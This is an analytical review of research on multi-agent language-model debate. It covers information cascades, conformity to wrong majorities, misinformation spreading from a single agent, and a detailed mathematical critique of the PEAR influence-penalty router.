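All the agents in a debate can settle on a wrong answer because one agent led the others to it, or because most agents started with the same mistake and the rest joined them. The remedy depends on the cause, because limiting a leader's influence doesn't correct a mistaken majority.

### Information cascades

In 1992 the economists Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch described how people who reason well can all make the same wrong choice. In their model, people choose in turn between two options. Each person has some private evidence and sees what earlier people chose, but not the evidence behind those choices. An information cascade begins when the earlier choices outweigh any evidence the next person could have. That person follows the others whatever their own evidence, and so does everyone after them.

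Suppose each person's evidence points to the right option 60% of the time, and people follow their own evidence when the two sides balance.

1. The first person follows their own evidence, and so does the second.
2. If both chose C, the third person counts two pieces of evidence for C. One piece of evidence for D can't outweigh them, so the third person chooses C either way.
3. The fourth person learns nothing from the third choice and faces the same decision.

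The first two people are both right 36% of the time and both wrong 16% of the time. If they disagree, their evidence cancels out and the process starts again. The cascade is therefore wrong in 16 of every 52 cases, or 31%, however many people follow. A majority vote among 101 people who each used their own evidence would be wrong only about 2% of the time.

Everyone in this example is equally well connected, confident and persuasive. The people who start the cascade have influence because they choose before there is a trend to follow.

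Xu and colleagues' sequential debates are closest to this model, because only the first speaker answers without seeing another answer. In a simultaneous debate, every agent first answers alone, so a cascade can't form before the group has seen several independent answers. Agents in a debate also give reasons, which the people in the model never see, and can change their answers later. If a simultaneous debate ends with all agents agreeing on a wrong answer, either none of them ever had the right answer or those that had it gave it up.

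### When the initial majority is wrong

Batra and colleagues studied simultaneous debates in which three copies of a model started with a 2–1 split and ended in unanimity. The initial majority's answer prevailed in 76% of these debates for Qwen3.5-9B, 73% for Llama-3.1-8B and 83% for Gemma-4-E4B. When the unanimous answer was wrong, the figures were 76%, 80% and 84%, so a lone agent could have won over the other two in at most about a quarter of those debates.

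Exchanging messages made a wrong majority harder to escape. When the initial majority was wrong, Qwen and Llama debates both ended with all three agents on that wrong answer 76% of the time. In the reflection control, this happened 54% of the time for Qwen and 43% for Llama. (Those rates are high partly because some groups agreed on the error from the start.)

Across all the questions Batra and colleagues could score, agents unanimously agreed on a wrong answer more often after debate than after reflection, by 3.1 percentage points in Qwen, 3.6 in Gemma and 7.4 in Llama. Yet debate was also slightly more accurate than a vote on the first answers. Both can happen because debate can turn a two-to-one majority for a wrong answer into a unanimous one. The group's answer stays the same, but the user no longer sees the dissent that might have warned them. Qwen debates ended on a wrong answer for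 10.8% of questions, and all three agents agreed on it in about nine in ten of those cases (9.8% of all questions).

Longer debates rarely reopened a settled question. After twelve rounds, 94% to 99% of the groups that had initially disagreed were unanimous, compared with about 36% under reflection. On these questions, three debating agents were worth only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, against 1.70 to 2.10 under reflection. Much of the loss of independence came early, since the debating groups were already down to 1.15 to 1.33 after three rounds.

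*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that other agents' answers had a similar effect on a larger model, GPT-4o. The researchers showed the model four other agents' answers and controlled how many were right. When none was right, the model's accuracy was 6%. One right answer against three wrong ones raised it only to 14%, while two right answers raised it to 61% and three to 89%.

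### When one agent is misinformed

A single agent can still do damage. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave some agents in a debate a false passage that supported a wrong answer. The agents followed the ordinary procedure, and nobody told them to deceive or warned them that the passage might be false.

Each debate had three copies of one model, either Llama-3.3-70B, GLM-4.7-Flash or GPT-OSS-120B. The questions covered common sense, moral judgement and facts that take several steps to find. For comparison, the researchers asked the same model three separate times, with the false passage in the same number of prompts, and took a majority vote. This separates the effect of discussion from the effect of having more agents.

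| Agents that read the false passage | Debate compared with the equally exposed vote |
|---|---|
| None | Almost never a clear difference |
| One of three | Never clearly better, and 7 to 12 points less accurate on moral questions |
| Two or three | Up to 24 points more accurate in GLM and GPT-OSS, with mixed results in Llama |

When one of three agents is misinformed and the other two know the answer, a vote is right by two to one, but debate gives the misinformed agent several turns to win one of them over. When two agents are misinformed, the vote fails, and debate gives the informed agent the same chance to persuade one of them.

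On the common-sense questions, true information spread better than false information. Giving a true passage to one agent produced 48% to 81% of the gain from giving it to all three, while giving a false passage to one agent caused only 25% to 28% of the loss from giving it to all three. When all three agents had read the false passage, debate often beat the vote, perhaps because discussion exposed the passage's weaknesses. But these groups still scored 16 to 45 points below a single agent that hadn't read it.

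The misinformed agent had more influence because it disagreed with its peers more often, which gave it more chances to change their minds. It differed from a given peer in 50% to 93% of cases, compared with 7% to 39% for an uninformed agent. Agents that disagreed with it adopted its answer no more often than they adopted the answer of a dissenting agent that didn't have the passage.

Speaking order also mattered. Agents that disagreed with the misinformed agent after the first turn adopted its answer by the next turn 24% to 62% of the time when it spoke last, but at most 17% of the time when it spoke first. This doesn't necessarily contradict the first-speaker advantage that Xu and colleagues found, because the measure excludes agents that the misinformed agent persuaded during the first turn. When it speaks first, the others read its message before giving their first answers, so those that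 still disagree have already resisted it once.

The method for choosing the final answer can add to this advantage. Becker and colleagues also tested a rule that takes the last speaker's final answer as the group's. With one misinformed agent, voting was 6 to 13 points more accurate than this rule on moral questions, mainly because the rule sometimes let the misinformed agent decide.

The researchers used only passages that two other models had judged misleading, so ordinary mistakes would probably do less harm. A one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable raised accuracy by up to 18 points under voting when all the agents had read the false passage. The warning did not clearly lower accuracy when the passage was true.

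These results suggest that most unanimous wrong answers come from an initial majority that was already wrong, while a persuasive minority can make a debate less accurate than a vote on the first answers. A debate that always adopts the initial majority's answer is exactly as accurate as that vote. A debate does worse only if it overturns right majorities more often than wrong ones, which one misinformed agent can cause.

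### Consensus without a leader

A group can also reach a biased consensus when every agent has equal influence. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, adapts a physics model of how magnetic materials align. Identical agents choose between options A and B, read one another's choices and choose again. Let m be the share choosing A minus the share choosing B. On average:

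next m = tanh((conformity × number of agents read × m + bias) ÷ noise)

The function tanh leaves small numbers almost unchanged and brings large positive or negative ones close to 1 or −1. Conformity is how strongly one other agent's choice influences an agent, and bias is an agent's own tendency towards one option. Noise is the randomness in the agents' answers. Designers control it mainly through temperature, a setting for how randomly a model picks its words.

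The outcome depends on the combined pull of the other agents:

group pull = conformity × number of agents read ÷ noise

A weak bias stays weak if the group pull is below about 1, but each round amplifies it if the pull is higher. The next table starts with agents that would choose A about 52% of the time on their own.

| Rounds of discussion | Share choosing A, group pull of 0.5 | Share choosing A, group pull of 2 |
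|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52% | 52% |
| 1 | 54% | 57% |
| 2 | 54% | 67% |
| 3 | 55% | 81% |
| 6 | 55% | 98% |

The stronger group pull turns a slight preference into near-unanimity, even though no agent has a privileged position and influence entropy would be 1 throughout. If the preference is a shared misconception, making influence more equal can't prevent the wrong consensus. In small groups, the change around a pull of 1 is gradual because chance differences in the agents' answers matter more.

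Okawa tested these predictions on two tasks with no right answer. In one, agents chose between the symbols O and I, and in the other they decided whether a man or a woman should do a given set of jobs. The eleven models included GPT-4.1, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek V3. At low temperatures, groups became nearly unanimous within a few rounds even when their initial bias was weak. Higher temperatures, fewer links between agents and mixing different models all weakened the effect.

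However, low temperature also makes agents agree without any discussion, because the formula divides the bias by the noise as well. An agent with a slight preference for O will choose it almost every time if its answers contain little randomness. Okawa's estimates of conformity from the gender task were positive for DeepSeek and several Llama and Qwen models but negative for the GPT models. Agreement among the GPT models at low temperatures may therefore come more from shared bias than from mutual influence.

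### When discussion lowers accuracy

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested larger groups on harder questions. Ten copies of a small model debated for three rounds, each reading shortened reasoning from the other nine. In one control, agents revised alone. In a second, they read other agents' reasoning about unrelated problems, which shows whether the content of the messages matters or only the added text.

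| Test and model | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Revision alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Mathematics, Ministral-3-8B | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| Mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| Science and logic, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| Science and logic, Ministral-3-8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Science and logic, Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

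Debate never did better than revision alone and used two to three and a half times as many tokens, the units of text that models process. The differences for Llama were not statistically significant. For Qwen, relevant reasoning from other agents was less useful than reasoning about different problems, though the reasoning about different problems may have contained helpful calculation methods.

The models failed in different ways. Debate made Qwen's agents agree more. On the mathematics problems, 83.5% of them supported the most common answer after debate, compared with 73.0% after revision alone. Ministral's agents agreed less, at 42.3% after debate and 55.2% after revision alone. Ministral agents that started with the right answer abandoned it 70% of the time after reading the others' reasoning. Ministral's group lost accuracy because its agents became confused, without settling on a common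 error.

Reading fewer messages didn't help much. When Qwen's agents read two others instead of nine, the rate at which they adopted the previous round's most common answer fell only from 73% to 69% on mathematics. (The measure counts right answers as well as wrong ones, so it doesn't show how often conformity did harm.)

Bertalanič and Fortuna also report that groups often discarded a right answer that at least one agent had given. On the mathematics problems, a right answer appeared somewhere in 53% of Ministral's groups, but only 21% chose it. This comparison is less informative on the four-option science and logic questions, where at least one of ten agents guessing at random would give the right answer 94% of the time.

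Groups of different models can lose accuracy too. Wynn and colleagues compared a vote on first answers with a vote after two rounds of debate, using 100 questions per test and repeating each experiment five times. On common-sense questions, accuracy fell after debate in all ten groups. The table shows the changes for some of them in percentage points.

| Group | Common sense | General knowledge | School mathematics |
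|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | −0.8 | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| Three Llama-3.1-8B | −4.4 | −3.8 | −3.4 |
| Two Llama-3.1-8B and one Mistral-7B | −8.0 | −8.2 | −6.8 |
| Two GPT-4o-mini and one Mistral-7B | −2.2 | −2.0 | −0.4 |

Debate hurt a group of two Llama agents and one Mistral agent roughly twice as much as a group of three Llama agents. Mistral was much weaker than the other two models, so two stronger agents didn't reliably keep a weaker one from misleading the group. But the weaker model can't explain all of the loss, because debate also hurt the all-Llama group. The changes for the groups with GPT-4o-mini are mostly within the margin of error.

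### Persuasion, instability and outward agreement

An agent may change its answer during a debate even if the other agents didn't influence it. To separate these changes from ones the other agents caused, Hao and colleagues tested five GPT-4o agents on MMLU-Pro questions. Whenever the first answers differed, each agent answered again under three separate conditions. It saw nothing from the other agents in one, only their answers in another, and their answers with reasons in the third.

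When agents answered a second time without seeing any messages, they changed their answer in 37% of 5,200 attempts. The table shows the number of these changes first, then the number of agents that adopted another agent's answer only after seeing answers or reasons.

| What preceded the change | Changes | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsidering alone | 1,923 | 452 | 727 | 744 |
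| Seeing the others' answers | 960 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Seeing their reasons as well | 487 | 166 | 146 | 175 |

Agents changed their answers more often from reconsidering on their own than from seeing other agents' answers and reasons combined. Seeing other agents' answers corrected slightly more errors than it caused, but agents that changed only after reading the reasons were misled slightly more often than corrected. These gains and losses cancelled out in the group's vote, where full debate and reconsidering alone both reached 77.35% accuracy. Each method got 107 questions right that the other got wrong.

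The instability also varies between models. On the same benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers when it reconsidered alone, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. A count of changed answers could therefore make Qwen3-Plus look easily persuaded even if no other agent had influenced it.

Hao and colleagues asked for more independent thinking from the agents most likely to switch answers. Among these agents, harmful switches fell by 1.4 percentage points and helpful ones by 2.1, with no detectable gain in accuracy. Reducing influence without knowing which agents are right can prevent corrections as well as errors.

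An agent can also change its stated answer while its internal state still reflects the reasoning behind the old one. Ni and Zou (*Silent Dissent*, 2026) tested this with questions that require an unstated intermediate step. To name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família stands, a model has to identify Spain before answering Madrid. After the model answered, scripted agents all gave a wrong answer, such as Rome. The researchers then checked whether the model's internal state still pointed to Spain when it gave its second answer.

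The questions covered only facts that the model knew, and it had just answered them correctly. One scripted agent persuaded a model at most 10% of the time. Three scripted agents persuaded Qwen3.5-4B 8% of the time, Gemma-4-E4B 25%, Qwen3.6-27B 39% and Llama-3.1-8B 90%. When a model gave in, words for the original intermediate step ranked among the 100 most prominent more often than words for an unrelated step. The difference was 85 percentage points in Qwen3.5-4B, 22 in Qwen3.6-27B, 24 in Gemma-4-E4B and only 3 in Llama-3.1-8B.

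An internal trace of Spain doesn't prove that the model still believes the answer is Madrid, because the question itself can evoke Spain. Ni and Zou describe the trace as a represented premise, not a belief. They also found that agents that gave in had traces of the intermediate step behind the wrong answer. The result does show that a unanimous vote can hide differences between agents that were persuaded and agents that merely went along.

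One of the models Ni and Zou tested, Qwen3.5-4B, gave in 8% of the time when it could see its own earlier answer and 89% of the time when they hid it. Dropping agents' earlier answers from their prompts to save space could therefore make the agents much easier to sway.

### Whether stronger models resist better

Most of these debates used small models of about 7 to 10 billion parameters. Greater ability seems to help in some cases. In experiments by Wynn and colleagues, groups of Llama-3.1-8B lost about four points, while groups of GPT-4o-mini lost almost nothing.

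Using larger models doesn't solve the problem. The models Becker and colleagues tested included one with 70 billion parameters and one with 120 billion, and on moral questions a single misinformed agent still made debate perform worse than a vote. GPT-4o gained no more from debate than from reconsidering alone. In Ni and Zou's experiment, the larger Qwen model gave in more often than the smaller one. None of these studies ran debates among the most capable models of 2026, so the size of these effects in those models is unknown.

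### Two theories of whether debate helps

Choi and colleagues (2025) use a counting model to explain why debate may add little to a vote. In the model, each agent has a probability for every possible answer, gives an answer according to those probabilities, and then raises the probability of each answer it reads. If every agent is right 60% of the time, then on average 60% of the messages support the right answer, so reading them leaves the expected probability of the right answer at 60%.

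This can make a long debate less accurate than a simple vote. If such a group always ended in unanimity, it would be right 60% of the time, compared with 68% for a vote of five independent agents, because the whole group can adopt a minority answer by chance.

If agents adopted answers in proportion to their support, a 2–1 majority would win about 67% of the time. Batra and colleagues observed 73% to 83%, so real groups seem to follow majorities somewhat more than that, although Llama's figure is close enough to 67% that chance could explain the difference.

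The hidden-concept theory of Hu and colleagues (2025) allows debate to beat a vote on the agents' first answers. Suppose 40% of agents are right, and each agent reads an argument for the other side. If half of the wrong agents recognise the right argument, but only a fifth of the right agents accept the wrong one, 62% are right afterwards (0.8 × 40% + 0.5 × 60%). Most agents are then right, whereas a vote before the debate would have chosen the wrong answer.

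Some evidence supports this advantage for right answers. After accounting for how many agents supported each side, Hao and colleagues found that GPT-4o moved from a wrong answer to an available right one 33% of the time, and from a right answer to a wrong one 24% of the time. The advantage can only help when another agent has the right answer. Among the agents that started wrong and kept their answer when reconsidering alone, 49% had no correct agent to learn from.

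The counting model assumes that all answers carry equal weight. When influence is concentrated, this assumption fails and the expected result depends on which agents have the influence. In the five-agent star, the hub has a long-run influence of 0.38 and the other four agents share the rest.

| Hub is right | Each other agent is right | Expected share right with equal influence | Expected share right in the star |
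|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 40% | 65% | 60% | 55% |
| 80% | 55% | 60% | 65% |

If all agents are equally accurate, giving one of them more influence makes them more likely to be wrong together, which weakens a later vote even though the expected share of right answers stays the same.

Concentration also undermines the hope that more messages will reveal the right concept, since several of them may only repeat the hub's argument.

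## How a penalty on accumulated influence works

PEAR (Permutation-Equivariant Adaptive Routing) is the most direct attempt to stop a few agents from dominating a debate. Its router penalises assigning many targets to critique to agents whose earlier critiques the others accepted. PEAR needs no training. It ends with an ordinary majority vote, so the penalty affects only who criticises whom.

### One round of PEAR

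Feng and colleagues ran PEAR with five agents for five rounds. After the agents have answered alone, each round has five steps.

1. The router draws up a list of candidate graphs.
2. It scores each graph using the agents' current answers, confidence and accumulated influence.
3. It picks one graph at random, with better odds for higher scores.
4. The agents exchange critiques along the chosen graph and revise their answers.
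5. The router updates each agent's accumulated influence.

Accumulated influence returns to 0 for the next question, so an agent doesn't build up a reputation over many debates.

The candidate graphs all come from one template, a fixed pattern of links among five roles. Each role receives two critiques, so a round has 10 critiques, compared with 20 in a clique. The router creates candidates by varying which agent fills each role. There are 120 possible assignments, and the router in the accounting example considered 100 candidates. Feng and colleagues chose this kind of template to limit cost, to avoid the noise of having every agent read everyone's critiques, and to keep the number of candidates manageable.

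The router in this design can change which agent fills each role, but not the roles themselves. If one role in the template has four targets, some agent will have four targets in every round, so the penalty can only change which agent is the hub.

### How the router scores a graph

The score has three parts:

score = 0.4 × reward for useful disagreement − 0.7 × influence penalty − 0.7 × low-confidence penalty

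The reward, which Feng and colleagues call targeted diversity, is the share of critiques in which the source has a confidence of at least 4, the target has a confidence of at most 3, and the two have different answers.

The influence penalty multiplies each agent's accumulated influence by its number of targets:

influence penalty = sum of (accumulated influence × number of targets) ÷ 10

The low-confidence penalty is also an average over the ten critiques. A critique counts as 1 if its source has a confidence of 1, 0.5 if its source has a confidence of 2, and 0 otherwise.

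Each part lies between 0 and 1 before weighting. Feng and colleagues gave the penalties more weight because they wanted to control dominant and unreliable sources first. They worried that a larger reward for disagreement would spread noisy critiques.

In the first round of the accounting debate, only agent 3 had a confidence of 4, and all four of its critiques went to less confident agents with other answers. The reward is therefore 0.4. The influence penalty is 0 because every agent starts with a score of 0. Agent 5, with a confidence of 2, sent one critique, so the low-confidence penalty is 0.05. The graph scores 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.7 × 0.05, or 0.125. A graph in which every agent had two targets would score only 0.01, because agent 3 would send fewer critiques and agent 5 would send more.

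(The paper prints a score of 0.41 for this graph. That can't be right with the published weights, since even a perfect graph scores 0.4.)

The confidence cutoffs are fixed, so if overconfident agents all report a 4 or 5, no critique earns the reward or the low-confidence penalty, and the scores of different graphs can differ only through the influence penalty. Critiquing an agent that is wrong with a confidence of 4 or 5 also earns no reward, although such an agent may need correction most. The formulas use absolute thresholds, although Feng and colleagues describe the router as relying on relative comparisons of confidence instead.

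The code that Feng and colleagues published has different default settings from the paper.

| Setting | Paper | Default in the code |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the reward | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Weight of the influence penalty | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Weight of the low-confidence penalty | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Share of the old influence score kept each round | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Highest confidence that counts as low | 2 | 3 |
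| Rounds | 5 | 3 |
| Temperature of the random choice | Not given | 0.7 |

The code has a separate settings file for the main experiments, so the researchers did not necessarily run them with these defaults.

### The penalty with one influential agent

Suppose one agent, the leader, has an accumulated influence of 0.8 and the other four have 0.2 each. If the leader critiques four agents and the others send the remaining six of the ten critiques, the penalty is (0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 6) ÷ 10, or 0.44. If the leader critiques one agent and the others send nine critiques, the penalty falls to 0.26.

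| Leader's targets | Influence penalty | Amount subtracted from the score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.31 |

Each extra target for the leader raises the penalty by 0.06. How much this matters depends on the temperature, which controls the randomness of the router's choice:

chance of choosing a graph = e^(its score ÷ temperature) ÷ sum of the same quantity over all candidates

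At a temperature close to 0, the router almost always picks the graph with the highest score. At a high temperature, it picks almost at random. At the code's default of 0.7, it is only 1.2 times as likely to pick a graph that gives the leader one target as an otherwise equal graph that gives it four.

The next table shows the leader's prospects under a template whose roles have 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 targets, as in the first round of the accounting debate. It assumes that the router considers all 120 assignments and that only the influence penalty differs between them.

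| Router | Chance that the leader gets the hub role | Leader's average number of targets |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 20% | 2.00 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 18% | 1.93 |
| Temperature 0.1 | 8% | 1.60 |
| Temperature close to 0 | 0% | 1.00 |

At a temperature of 0.7, the penalty hardly affects the leader. The other parts of the score would have little effect either, since one more useful disagreement makes a graph only 6% more likely. Yet in the experiments, 68% of PEAR's critiques linked agents with different answers, compared with 50% under random routing. The researchers may therefore have used a lower temperature, or the code may rescale the scores before the random choice.

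### Persuasiveness and reach

Accumulated influence is built from adoption rates, so it doesn't reflect how many agents a source persuades. In the next table, two agents start with a score of 0 and send critiques for one round.

| Agent | Critiques sent | Critiques accepted | Accumulated influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 4 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Outer agent | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

The hub persuaded twice as many agents as the outer agent but has half its score. In the next round, the router will therefore penalize the outer agent more than the hub when it assigns targets. This doesn't match Feng and colleagues' description of the penalty as a brake on agents that have persuaded many targets. A score that divided an agent's accepted critiques by all accepted critiques in the round would fit that description better.

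The penalty also fades quickly, since an agent that persuades all its targets in round 1 and none afterwards has a score of only 0.125 at the start of round 4. If the agents accept one another's confirmations once they agree, all their scores rise towards 1, and the penalty no longer distinguishes between them.

Because every score starts at 0, the penalty can't affect the first round, so it didn't contribute to the correction in the accounting debate. A wrong agent with four targets could do the same amount of damage before the penalty had any effect.

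The score is also assigned to an agent, not to its answer. Suppose a leader persuades two agents to adopt its answer, C. Their own influence scores may still be low, so if they report a confidence of 4, the router is likely to send them to an unsure agent that holds D. The penalty can thus reduce the leader's reach while its answer continues to spread through its followers.

### When every agent has the same number of targets

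If every agent has two targets, the influence penalty is the same for every candidate graph. In the example with one leader, it is always (2 × 0.8 + 8 × 0.2) ÷ 10, or 0.32. Subtracting the same amount from every score doesn't change the odds of any graph, so the penalty has no effect.

A theorem in the paper, Theorem 5, shows the same thing. It gives the effect of an agent's accumulated influence on its expected number of targets in the next round:

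change in expected targets per unit of influence = −influence weight × variance of the agent's number of targets ÷ (temperature × 10)

The variance measures how much the agent's number of targets differs between the graphs the router might choose. If the agent always has 2 targets, the variance and the effect are both 0. For roles with 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 targets, the variance is 1.2 when all assignments are equally likely. With that variance and a temperature of 0.7, raising an agent's influence from 0.2 to 0.8 lowers its expected number of targets by about 0.07, which agrees with the table above.

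Feng and colleagues conclude from the theorem that more influence can only reduce an agent's future reach, which is correct if "reduce" includes no change. The low-confidence penalty has the same limitation because it also depends only on how many targets each source has. With equal numbers of targets, the reward for useful disagreement would be the only part of the score with any effect.

It is unclear whether PEAR's template gives every agent the same number of targets. Feng and colleagues call the template "k-regular", with k equal to 2. In graph theory, a regular directed graph usually has equal numbers of incoming and outgoing links at every point, which would make both penalties useless. But they define the term only by incoming links. Their code's documentation also describes a "k_regular" template of degree 2 in which each agent receives a fixed number of critiques, without specifying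 how many it sends.

In the accounting example, the sources have 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 targets in round 1 but two each in rounds 2 and 3. Reassigning agents to the same roles couldn't produce both patterns, so the example doesn't follow the procedure in the paper. It would fit a router that can choose any graph in which each agent receives two critiques. With five agents, there are 7,776 such graphs, and an agent can have from zero to four targets.

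One result suggests that some agents in the experiments did have more targets than others. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average confidence of the sources was 0.78 in PEAR and about 0.6 in the other debates. Feng and colleagues attribute the higher confidence to the low-confidence penalty, which could have this effect only if some agents sent more critiques than others. However, the agents in PEAR may simply have been more confident overall.

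If every agent did have two targets, any difference in accuracy between PEAR with and without the influence penalty would have to come from chance or something else in the code.

### When the penalty outweighs a correction

The reward and the influence penalty can have opposite effects on the score. We can compare them by calculating how much a single critique adds to the score before the division by ten. The table uses the same leader, with an influence of 0.8, and other agents with an influence of 0.2.

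| Critique | Reward | Influence penalty | Low-confidence penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A confident follower passes the leader's answer to an unsure agent that disagrees | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.26 |
| Another agent with a confidence of 3 or more criticises an agent that agrees with it | 0 | 0.14 | 0 | −0.14 |
| The confident leader corrects an unsure agent that disagrees | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0 | −0.16 |
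| Another agent with a confidence of 2 criticises any agent | 0 | 0.14 | 0.35 | −0.49 |
| The confident leader criticises an agent that agrees with it | 0 | 0.56 | 0 | −0.56 |

The leader's correction scores slightly worse than a critique between two agents that already agree. The reward adds 0.4 to the score and each unit of influence subtracts 0.7, so the leader's correction ranks lower whenever the leader's influence exceeds the other source's by more than 0.4 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.57. The router then selects the critique between agreeing agents over a possible correction, even if the leader is right.

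With the published settings, the gap can't get this large before round 3, because an agent whose critiques are all accepted has a score of 0.5 after one round and 0.75 after two. The code's default settings allow it sooner, because they lower the threshold to 0.2 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.29, and such an agent has a score of 0.4 after the first round.

A follower can still pass a right answer to the unsure agent, and this is the highest-scoring option in the table. The penalty does the most harm when the leader has persuasive arguments but no follower is confident enough to repeat them. This could happen if the targets accept parts of the leader's critiques but keep their own answers, since the leader's score rises even when nobody switches.

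These comparisons assume that the router can replace one source with another and leave the other nine critiques unchanged. If it can only reassign agents to fixed roles, every change affects several critiques at once, and the outcome depends on the total score. The random choice also makes small differences unimportant, such as the gap of 0.02 between the leader's correction and the idle critique, which changes the score of the whole graph by only 0.002.

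### What the other theorems prove

The name "permutation-equivariant" refers to Theorem 1, which concerns the agents' labels. If agents 1 and 2 swap names but keep their answers, confidence and influence, each graph is as likely as before, except that the two names are swapped in it. The router therefore can't favour an agent because of its number.

This property doesn't guarantee equal influence, since a router that always gave four targets to the most confident agent would have it too. The property also requires the router to consider all 120 possible assignments. If the router considers only 100, the property holds on average over many random lists of candidates but may fail for a particular list.

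Theorem 2 shows that averaging any router's choices over all the ways of naming the agents leaves expected accuracy unchanged if the agents are interchangeable, as copies of one model are. Treating names equally therefore doesn't improve accuracy by itself, and any gain has to come from how the router uses the agents' answers, confidence and influence. The theorem doesn't apply to a group of different models, because those agents aren't interchangeable.

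Theorem 3 limits how far a router's accuracy on a sample of questions can differ from its accuracy on questions of the same kind in general. The limit depends on the complexity of the set of possible routers, meaning how varied they are. Feng and colleagues state in their abstract that PEAR reduces this complexity, but they prove only that restricting the set to routers that treat names equally doesn't increase it.

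Theorem 4 is the closest the paper comes to a proof that the penalty improves answers. It starts from an assumption about the expected gain from each critique, measured in additional correct agents:

gain from a critique ≥ a × reward − b × source's influence − c × low-confidence penalty − margin of error

The constants a, b and c can't be negative. Feng and colleagues then sum over the ten critiques. If the router uses a, b and c as its weights, its score is a guaranteed minimum for the average gain per critique, apart from the margin of error. At a temperature close to 0, the router picks the graph with the highest guaranteed minimum.

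The theorem can't provide evidence that critiques from influential sources are worth less, because its assumption already contains that idea. The assumption can hold even if influential sources give the best critiques, because it sets only a minimum for a critique's value. Suppose a critique from the leader adds 0.3 correct agents on average, and a critique from any other agent adds 0.1. With b equal to 0.7 and the other terms at 0, the minimum is −0.56 for the leader and −0.14 for the others. Both kinds of critique exceed their minimum, but a router that maximises the minimum would choose the less useful kind.

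Influential sources may add less because their targets have already received their arguments. But the reward for sending the leader back to a target already drops to 0 once the target adopts the leader's answer, so the influence penalty makes a difference mainly when the target still disagrees. A target that has rejected the leader's argument might well reject it again, but PEAR doesn't record which agents have received critiques from which source, so it applies the same penalty to a critique that would bring the argument to a new target.

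The assumption also treats the gains from separate critiques as additive. But in the accounting debate, two agents gave agent 1 the same correction, and the second correction may have added nothing.

Finally, the guarantee weakens as the router's choices become more random. The theorem subtracts the temperature times the natural logarithm of the number of candidates from the best score. With 100 candidates and a temperature of 0.7, it subtracts 3.2 from a score that can be at most 0.4, which leaves -2.8 per critique. Over ten critiques, the theorem therefore guarantees only that the group won't lose more than 28 correct agents in a round, which is always true of a group of five. Even with a perfect graph, the guaranteed gain is positive only at temperatures below about 0.09. The guarantee also covers only a single round, so it doesn't show that the final vote will improve.

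### Why the penalty ignores who is right

Feng and colleagues intend the penalty to apply whether or not the influential agent's current answer is correct. They describe it as a structural defence against errors that spread through the group. The router receives the agents' answers, confidence and influence scores but not the correct answer, so it cannot restrict the penalty to influential agents that are wrong.

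The penalty therefore limits the leader's reach, which leaves more agents free to find the error if the leader is wrong. If the leader is right, the group loses some direct corrections, but followers can still pass on the answer, and there may be more rounds. A related reason, given in the code's documentation, is to avoid repeatedly exposing the group to the same source.

Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026) support the premise that a router can't observe which agent is right in *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*. They use a version of the averaging model in which agents keep part of their first opinion. Their analysis implies that a group can outperform both single agents and fixed combinations of agents when routing reflects competence. But competence is hidden in practice, so they study how influence arises from observable signals, such as an agent's confidence in itself and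 how far the others already agree with it.

PEAR reduces an agent's reach when its critiques are accepted, but accepted critiques are also an observable sign of competence. Whether the penalty is wise depends on how much more persuasive right agents are than wrong ones, if at all. Hao and colleagues' figures for GPT-4o suggest that right agents are more persuasive, with 33% for switches from wrong to right and 24% for switches from right to wrong. If targets respond to critiques in the same way, the odds that an agent is right are multiplied by 33 ÷ 24, or about 1.4, when it persuades one target.

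| Targets persuaded | Chance that the source is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 58% |
| 3 | 72% |

(The table assumes that the source was equally likely to be right or wrong at the start, and that the targets decide independently. Copies of one model probably don't, so the last figure is likely to be too high.)

Under these assumptions, the penalty tends to take targets away from agents that are more likely than average to be right. If right and wrong critiques were equally persuasive, acceptance would be unrelated to correctness, and spreading critiques more evenly would not have this drawback. If wrong answers were more persuasive, as they might be on questions with a common misconception, the penalty would favour agents that are more likely to be right.

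A router that doesn't account for whether agents are correct can therefore still err in a predictable direction. The penalty is worth using only if the damage from a dominant wrong agent outweighs the corrections lost from agents that are right. That depends on how often each case occurs, which the formulas don't determine.

### Other ways to limit an agent's influence

The simplest alternative is a hard cap on the number of agents each agent can critique. With ten critiques and five agents, a limit of two targets each gives every agent equal reach in every round, including the first. A cap doesn't require influence scores or a choice of temperature. But it prevents the router from having a confident dissenter critique four unsure agents, as PEAR did in the accounting debate. Influence may also remain unequal, since some agents may still be more persuasive or more stubborn.

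*CortexDebate* (2025) gives each link between two agents its own weight, which represents how much the target is expected to improve by debating with that source. The weights change during the debate, and each agent reads only the agents linked to it. A source can therefore lose its link to an agent it doesn't help while keeping its links to those it does. PEAR's penalty is cruder because a high influence score counts equally against all of a source's critiques. But CortexDebate depends on estimating improvement correctly without knowing the right answer.

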